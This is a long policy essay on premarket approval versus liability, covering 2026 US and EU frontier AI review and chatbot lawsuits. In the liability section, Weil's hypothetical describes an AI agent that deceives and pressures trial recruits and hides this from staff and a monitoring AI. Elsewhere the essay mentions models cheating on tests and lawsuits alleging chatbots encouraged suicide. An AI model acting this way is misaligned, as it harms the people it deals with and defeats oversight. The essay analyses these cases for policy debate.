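No single explanation works, partly because a country can want approval but lack the means to run it, or the reverse. Demand for approval grows when harm is sudden and large, when victims cannot trace it or collect damages, or when customers are too frightened to buy. It also grows after a disaster or a request from the industry. Approval is feasible only if the product stays much the same after the test, the test predicts what will happen in use, and the agency has enough staff to judge the applications and some way to stop unapproved sales. Parson similarly separates knowing enough about a risk from having the power to control it.

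Europe shows that an authority can approve a car's design before sale, but few Americans asked for that in 1966 and the industry would have fought it. Supplements were just as feasible to test, but millions of their users sided with the makers. Many people wanted the government to check new industrial chemicals, but there were too many chemicals to test cheaply. There was little demand for software approval because most failures wasted only time or money, and approval was impractical because any approved version would soon be out of date.

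Medicines acquired the means in two stages, because animal tests could already expose a poison in 1938 but good trials of effectiveness came later.

Approval does not always depend on a valid test. Reactors need licences even though nobody can run a full-scale trial of the worst accident. An agency can manage with less knowledge when there are few plants and it can watch each one closely. Parson describes a similar case from the early 1970s, when biologists were unsure whether combining DNA from different organisms might create something dangerous. They could pause their experiments and then tighten laboratory rules because the field was small and depended heavily on public money. Officials would have found it much harder to pause something that thousands of unconnected companies were already selling.

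Medicines and pesticides are the two cases in the table where an agency has long both ordered the tests and made decisions based on the results. Both products have a fixed formula that laboratories can study. Carpenter and colleagues' model of approval assumes that experiments are unbiased and that everyone can observe them. Tests can mislead when that assumption fails, as they did with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software made them behave differently when it detected a test.

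Parson expects trouble with technologies that are hard to define. People give one name to a mixture of methods and uses, argue over whether the whole thing is dangerous, and write rules that cover harmless activities and miss harmful ones. Researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning with such rules. Parson's other examples include nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

### How much ten cases can prove

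With nine features and ten cases, a pattern could easily appear by chance. If none of the features had any influence, and each had a 50% chance of matching the outcome in any given case, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one matched in eight or more cases. The cases are also not independent. When the Council on Environmental Quality proposed a law for industrial chemicals in 1971, it could point to the testing that Congress already required for drugs and pesticides.

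These cases are also famous, and Wiener and his co-authors criticized Vogel for relying on famous cases. Historians write about the elixir because a law followed. They are much less likely to write about a poisoning that led only to a fine and a few lawsuits, so the table probably overstates the effect of disasters. A fairer test would start from a random sample of accidents or products and record what governments did about each one, if anything.

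The hardest problem is that regulation helped create some of the features that seem to explain it. Approval can reduce the number of firms, for example. In Huber's illustration, a company that must spend $20m testing a pesticide will not apply if it expects to earn only $19m, however safe the product is. Having a few large firms may therefore be as much a result of approval as a reason for it. Aircraft designs are stable partly because changing a certified one means going back to the FAA. Reactor owners can pay for a fairly large accident only because Congress made them contribute to a shared fund.

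The law that required controlled trials also helped establish them. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) quotes Steven Galson, then head of the FDA's drug centre, as saying that such trials were "still developing" before 1962 and that the agency's enforcement did much to make them the norm. Galson had an interest in giving the FDA credit, but the timing supports him. At Senate hearings in the years before the law passed, pharmacologists had to explain how the typical drug study differed from a well-controlled one.

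## Government review of frontier AI models before release

As of December 2026, no American or European law in force requires a company to get permission before releasing a frontier AI model. But in June 2026 a US government order led one company to withdraw two models worldwide for 18 days, and officials asked another company to hold back a third. Critics on the left and the right call this licensing, while the administration calls its review process voluntary.

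### From reporting duties to voluntary review

In 2023 OpenAI called for licences for the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models above a set amount of computing power to tell the government about their plans and safety tests, but they did not have to wait for approval. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

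The administration became more worried in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of security flaws in major operating systems on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said officials were considering an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". That would have put the burden of proof on the company, as drug law does. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about a similar policy, then signed an order less than two weeks later.

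Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, is much weaker than what Hassett described. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, directs officials to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no minimum period and no rule for what happens if officials find something alarming.

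The order also bars reading this section to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the clause left in place the government's existing powers under other laws, and ten days later officials used one of them.

### Export controls on two models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against helping hackers, and Mythos only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

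On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials gave the company only verbal evidence of the problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same security flaws. The company trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. If Anthropic is right, officials forced a product off the market over a capability that competitors' products also had. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account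 because the government has not published its evidence.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis noting that when a foreigner uses a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

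### A request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

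*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The limited preview had lasted 12 days.

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI describes its own limit as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. The company had good reason to agree, although Cybersecurity Dive reports that it also objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default".

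Suppose each day off the market costs a company $10m, so waiting 12 days costs $120m. If defying officials could lead only to an 18-day shutdown costing $180m, the company should launch unless it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above two in three. But on 26 June nobody outside the government knew when Fable would return. If a shutdown might last for months and cost $1.2bn in sales and lost customers, waiting is cheaper whenever the chance of a shutdown is above 10%.

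### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risk. A company can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. A mixed group of administration officials reviews the model, and the company may have to limit its own employees' access during the review. This limit could reduce the risk from models that a company uses internally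 before anyone else has seen them.

The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. That spares their developers a review, but it also means no review of the Chinese open-weight models that most worry the US government. Some developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. A review could give buyers the confidence that Carpenter and colleagues described, even if nobody knows what requirements the model had to meet.

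In September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories include Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accept that national security may justify withholding some of the framework. Keeping the tests secret is sensible, because a company that knows how a test works can cheat on it, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing which models the framework covers or who makes the decision. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published the framework by mid-October.

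### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its safety commitments are voluntary, though Trump has called them "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

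Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it until 12 February 2027, 120 days, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force commissioned a study of AI risks at its first official meeting but did not discuss new laws or rules. One of its leaders is building a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems to the government. Such reports could give officials early warning, but a company can file one without seeking approval to release a model.

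### Whether this is licensing

Lutnick's order to Anthropic was a licence requirement in the ordinary legal sense, because it banned supplying the models to foreigners without permission. But the order came three days after release, so it worked more like a recall than premarket approval. The timing for GPT-5.6 was closer to premarket approval, but officials made a request rather than an order.

The White House fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls the framework voluntary. When the controls ended, however, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

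The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It objects mainly to a president holding this power without authority from Congress. Hypothetically, officials could secretly let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and refuse the Democrats. That example is invented, but the same administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to allow this temporarily, with public disclosure and court review.

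The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers the present arrangement worse in some ways, because the FDA has to follow a known process and base its decisions on specific risks. Adam Thierer, who argued for permissionless innovation, also complains of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

Two episodes in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system, and the government relaxed both restrictions within three weeks. But a company planning its next release has to consider that officials could impose similar restrictions again. The table compares the government's actions with the approval of a new drug.

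| | New drug | Voluntary framework | June export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company run tests? | Yes | No. It may let officials test the model | No |
| Has the government published its criteria? | Yes, in statutes and regulations | No | No |
| Must officials decide? | Yes. They have 180 days to approve or offer a hearing | No such duty in the order | No deadline that the government made public |
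| Can the company appeal? | Yes, through a hearing and then the courts | The order creates no right that a company could enforce | Anthropic negotiated privately, and a customer sued |
| What if officials say nothing? | The drug stays off the market | The company may lawfully release the model | The models stay unavailable to foreigners |

The framework therefore lacks the compulsory tests and formal veto of approval regulation. Officials have an informal veto instead, and its strength depends entirely on how much a company fears what they might do next. The FCC had similar leverage over ABC, although ABC, unlike OpenAI, held federal licences.

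An informal system can also miss dangers that a formal one would catch. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that important models may escape review if developers decline to take part or officials define "covered" models too narrowly, and that reviews may be too short to identify the risks.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress sets in law. Rasser also proposes a statutory review agency, with new emergency powers, and argues that the present system is especially open to capture. By Rasser's account, one company's unverified claims about a competitor's product led to a worldwide shutdown. But that company, Amazon, is also one of Anthropic's partners, so it had less to gain from the shutdown than a pure rival would.

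### What European law requires

The European Union imposes much more extensive legal duties. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold common in American bills. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

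A developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice. Under the code, the developer gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's safety, normally by the time of release, but nobody has to approve it before the model goes on sale. According to CSIS, the Act does not require outside testing either.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

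The Act combines compulsory testing with self-certification and recall. It goes further than American car law because developers must look for risks that no written standard describes. But like American carmakers, they can sell without prior approval, and officials can object afterwards. The EU requires approval before the sale of a new car model but not of a new AI model, which is another reason to doubt that Europe simply prefers more caution.

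### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including their risk assessments, by the time they release it. The maximum fine is $1m per violation.

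New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state's officials approve the plan or the model. Both laws mainly require disclosure, but they also hold companies to what they have published.

Stricter proposals failed before the current laws passed. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely. New York's legislators removed compulsory outside evaluations from RAISE, and California's removed them from SB 53, so companies there only have to disclose whether they used any. Illinois has since approved a bill, SB 315, that makes outside evaluation compulsory. CSIS concludes that the laws that passed mostly resemble what leading companies already did. Many of NHTSA's later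 car standards also resembled what leading carmakers already did.

The state laws also define catastrophe narrowly, generally as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1bn in damage. European law covers a wider range of harm, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

### Bills before Congress

Trump wants a light national law to replace the states' rules. A June 2026 draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have required companies to publish safety reports before releasing frontier models and to submit to audits by licensed organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

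In July the two representatives put forward the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It too would require a public report on each new frontier model before or at release. The biggest developers, with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor would report to the government at least every six months on whether the expected benefits of the company's models outweighed their catastrophic risks.

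This test resembles the EPA's test for pesticides, but the EPA applies its test before sale, while the auditor's schedule does not depend on a model's release date. The government would license the auditor, not the model.

Large developers would also need a current disclosure statement on file to develop or release any frontier model. The statement lists only owners, offices and contacts, so the requirement is weaker than the licence it resembles. The fine for not having one is $10,000 a day, or $3.65m a year, which is very little for a company that by definition has spent at least $1bn on AI in three years. Violating the reporting rules could cost up to $1m a day.

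Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make early government access to frontier models compulsory. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model at least 21 days before release. The minimum fine for withholding access would be $100,000 a day. After those 21 days, the developer could release the model even if the NSA had not finished testing or had found a serious problem, because the agency could only offer guidance. Even under the 1976 chemical law, the EPA could restrict a new chemical it was concerned about.

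In September 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were drafting another bill. Semafor considered it the only bill with a real chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would deal with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats.

### An industry-run regulator

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and a government agency supervises. Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

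The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that the White House was reviewing a similar plan within days. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that by October, Clayton had the option of letting companies set up a self-regulatory organisation under the September accord.

Such a body could hire specialists more easily than a government agency, since most people who can test these models work in the industry. But companies would pay for their own supervision, as European carmakers do. The Council's experts compare this to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They suggest that the writing of safety standards should be funded only from outside the industry, while companies could fund shared testing equipment.

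Established companies might also write standards that newcomers struggle to meet, as Stigler would expect. The proposal leaves open whether a company would only have to submit its model or also have to pass. If it had to pass, the United States would have premarket approval for frontier AI, with an industry body making the decision.

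## Could liability control the risks of frontier AI?

No American agency has to approve a frontier model before release, so the most general legal check on a careless developer is a lawsuit after something goes wrong. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes that negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product, so victims cannot count on product liability, which is sometimes stricter.

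### The lawsuits so far

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI. She sued the company and Google for negligence and for supplying a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and four similar ones, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

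In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. Ramakrishnan notes that the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* also challenges the company's decisions. It alleges that OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model early to beat Google by one day, and squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. Such allegations support a negligence claim. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

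Many similar suits followed. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, in which plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed thoughts of suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). More plaintiffs filed there in October. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

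In one of these cases, a ChatGPT user killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after the chatbot allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her executor sued in state court, her son's estate sued in federal court, and OpenAI failed to stop the federal case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

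A court can sometimes act before further harm occurs. In April 2026, a woman said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it again. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for about three weeks, until a fuller hearing (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). Her lawyers' *Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of negligent entrustment, the usual claim against someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. But she could ask for the order only because she knew who was threatening her and how.

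Plaintiffs are trying other legal theories too. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In July 2026 Google failed to win dismissal of a defamation suit that the activist Robby Starbuck brought over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, adds that courts have rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. That makes sense, because a chatbot produces its own words.

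State governments have turned to consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight mainly accuse the company of claiming that harmful products were safe. A state can usually bring such a claim without proving that the product injured a particular person, which is the hardest part of many private lawsuits. Iowa also objects to how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

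### Whether a victim would sue

Shavell's four factors were the chance of a lawsuit, who knows more about the risk, what each system costs to run, and whether the company could pay. In the chatbot cases, the chance of a lawsuit favors liability, because a family can often read the conversations and see which company made the chatbot.

Victims of AI-assisted crime will often know much less. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that the thief used AI, or which system it was. Even if the victim does find out, one company may have developed the model, another adapted it and a third sold it, and each can blame the others. As with the chemical tank, a developer that expects few lawsuits may leave out a worthwhile safeguard, even if it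 could easily pay every claim.

A developer can also argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts usually accept this defence if nobody could have foreseen the crime. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

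Van der Merwe and his co-authors point out that AI companies will struggle to call misuse unforeseeable, because they have publicly warned about it. But a warning that criminals might misuse chatbots does not show that a company should have spotted one particular gunman. Van der Merwe and his co-authors expect states to differ, as they have over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings.

Other harms leave nobody with a good legal claim. If an AI system spreads lies that change an election, no voter has suffered an injury that tort law recognises. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Under present law, even a negligent developer owes the customer no duty of care, because the loss is purely financial. He suggests that courts create such a duty when an AI agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a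 person did it.

Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence from especially bad behaviour, such as a chatbot urging a user to commit suicide. At present a plaintiff may need an expert to explain what the developer should have done, and many of the best experts used to work for AI developers or need their permission to study the models.

### Who knows more about the danger

Developers generally know much more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability on Shavell's theory. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that an agency is good at enforcing established safety practices but bad at getting companies to invent new ones. New methods matter because nobody yet knows how to make an extremely capable AI system reliably safe. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for them.

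This argument holds only if developers can foresee the harm. They often know more than officials and still miss something. Researchers at Amazon, for example, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic had missed. The company that sold Elixir Sulfanilamide also knew its product better than the FDA did, but it never checked whether the solvent was poisonous.

Companies that underestimate a model's danger are the most likely to release it. Suppose any of five companies could earn $1bn by releasing a model with an expected harm of $1.2bn. They estimate the harm at $0.8bn, $1.1bn, $1.2bn, $1.3bn and $1.6bn. Their average estimate is correct and four of them hold the model back, but the most optimistic company releases it. Van der Merwe and his co-authors see this as a strong reason to require certain precautions of every developer, however safe it thinks its own model is.

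In an extension of his 1983 model, Shavell showed that a company with too few assets to pay for all the harm it might do takes even less care if it also underestimates that harm. If it overestimates the harm, it may take enough care even though it could not pay in full.

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers in their models. If a company tests a model, discovers a danger and releases it anyway, the test results will help a plaintiff prove negligence. Ramakrishnan considers this problem especially serious for AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. He suggests that legislators could impose extra damages on companies that did not look for or disclose the harm they caused, and could make directors who had not hired independent auditors personally liable for a catastrophe. But he doubts that these changes would fully remove the incentive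 to avoid testing, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision.

### What each system would cost

Relying on courts instead of an agency saves little for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Ramakrishnan cites a *Bloomberg* report that big American technology companies would spend more than $700bn on AI in 2026. An agency with a budget of $200m would add less than 0.03% to that, although the delays it imposed could cost companies much more.

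Lawsuits are not especially cheap either. According to Bernard and Hendrix, nine state courts are due to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI in parallel. Cases can take years to reach judgment, and most settle, so developers may release several generations of models before a court rules on what reasonable care requires.

### What a developer could pay

The biggest companies could pay for almost any injury to one person. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100bn in profit in 2024, roughly 400 times what a jury ordered Tesla to pay over the fatal Autopilot crash in Florida. The threat of such verdicts will probably make developers more careful with chatbots.

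The disasters people fear from frontier AI could cost far more than a developer could pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the covid pandemic would cost the United States about $16tn, or 160 times Alphabet's profit for 2024. If a model helped somebody release a comparable virus, no developer could pay for more than a small fraction of the harm. A developer's shares might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars before the disaster, but they would lose much of that value when investors learned what had happened.

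Ramakrishnan shows how this affects a company's choices. A developer can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of $1tn in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% chance of $5tn. Suppose it has $800bn in assets and would earn an extra $1bn from the riskier release. Under strict liability it expects to lose 1% of $800bn, or $8bn, in either case, so it chooses the riskier release for the extra $1bn. The public's expected loss rises from $10bn to $50bn.

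Negligence liability works better here, because the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took proper care. If that release reduced the chance of losing in court by a quarter, it would save the developer $2bn and be worth choosing. This works only if juries can recognise proper care, which is difficult when the technology changes so quickly.

Liability may even make a company more reckless after an accident. A developer that expects a lawsuit to bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it might rush out a powerful new model before the trial in the hope of earning enough to survive.

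### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that no court can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer. He proposes that courts collect some of the money earlier, when a smaller accident shows that a system could have caused a catastrophe.

His plan starts with strict liability. In Noema, he compares building frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which already carry strict liability. After an accident, the jury would also ask whether the same system could easily have caused a disaster too large to compensate. If so, the jury would estimate the probability and size of that disaster and add its expected cost to the award as punitive damages.

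Weil gives the example of an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and pressures people, and hides this from the staff and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 patients, or $10m in all. The jury decides that using such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn, which is an expected loss of $2bn. Each patient would therefore receive $20m in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

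American law makes this difficult. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which a plaintiff could seldom prove in such a case. Courts are also wary of punitive damages far larger than the compensation, and in this example the ratio is 200 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. Weil replies that some precedents allow high multiples and that courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice. But a legislature could not override a constitutional limit.

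Setting the size of the award would also be hard. If the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.002% to 2%, the right award in Weil's example is between $20m and $20bn. Weil's best answer is that a regulator also has to estimate the risk to decide how strict to be, and has to do so earlier, without the jury's knowledge of how the system failed. In a later post for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that liability does not require people to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is.

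A harder problem is that the near miss might never happen. Suppose the developer in the example thought there was a one in ten chance that a small accident would reveal its system's deception. With an award of $2bn, it would expect to pay $200m for imposing a $2bn risk. For the expected payment to equal the risk, the award would have to be $20bn, which some developers could not pay.

Weil acknowledges that his plan works poorly if small accidents are unlikely to come before a catastrophe. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also accepts that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore set higher awards for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. But the jury would then have to judge how preventing those accidents affects that risk, as well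 as how large each risk is.

Strict liability might also keep a model off the market if most of its benefit goes to people other than the developer. Ramakrishnan's example is a model that helps some criminals attack computers but helps many more people defend them. Weil would deal with this by subsidising useful AI directly, which is sensible if the government can tell which AI is useful.

### Liability alongside regulation

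Weil was replying to van der Merwe and his co-authors, who think tort law should have a smaller role. If they had to choose, they would probably pick regulation over liability, because regulation can require precautions against harms that no company could pay for. But they see lawsuits as a valuable stopgap until Congress acts, and a useful addition afterwards.

Liability and regulation can strengthen each other. A court will usually treat a breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that ignores the rule risks damages as well as a fine. Complying with the rule does not normally protect a company from liability completely, so the company has a reason to do more than the rule requires. Lawsuits in many states are also harder for an industry to influence than a single agency.

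*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary safety standards already have legal force in negligence cases, because American courts ask what a reasonable company would do, not merely what most companies do. If one developer routinely tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, a plaintiff can ask why a rival did not. The safety plans that California now requires developers to publish could be useful evidence in such a case.

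### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. This is close to premarket approval, except that the insurer decides. The developer would also pay for the risk from the first day through its premiums, which may influence its managers more than a possible lawsuit years later.

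Insurers performed this role badly in early aviation, partly because pilots could simply fly without insurance. A legal requirement to carry insurance would solve that problem, but insurers would still have to be willing to sell it. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that insurers normally cap payouts, and that the worst AI accidents may be too uncertain and too large to insure. Some researchers also think people exaggerate how closely insurers supervise their customers.

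The Price-Anderson Act dealt with a similar shortage of nuclear insurance by combining compulsory cover with a shared industry fund and a cap on liability. A shared fund would be harder to build for AI because far fewer companies would contribute. If six companies each promised $10bn, the resulting $60bn would cover 6% of a $1tn loss.

Weil objects mainly to the cap. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the government can enforce good practice and limit what the owner owes. Nobody knows how to make the most capable AI systems safe, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. A capped system would help compensate victims, but it would give a developer no extra financial reason to prevent harm above the cap. However, even without a cap, a company cannot pay more than it has, so rejecting the cap solves the problem only if the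 near-miss awards or the insurance requirement work.

### Bills to extend or limit liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI as a product. It would let injured people sue developers under federal law for defective design or a failure to warn, and would stop developers from using contracts to escape liability. This would help the chatbot plaintiffs, especially in states whose courts still treat software as a service, but it would do little about a disaster whose damages the developer could not pay.

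In 2026 several senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI when someone misuses it or an agent hacks other systems (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Criminal penalties could deter executives even when their company is close to bankruptcy, because a prison sentence does not depend on the company's assets.

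States have made smaller changes. A 2025 California law bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers similar help to people injured by defective software, but it does not cover every claim that a company used AI carelessly.

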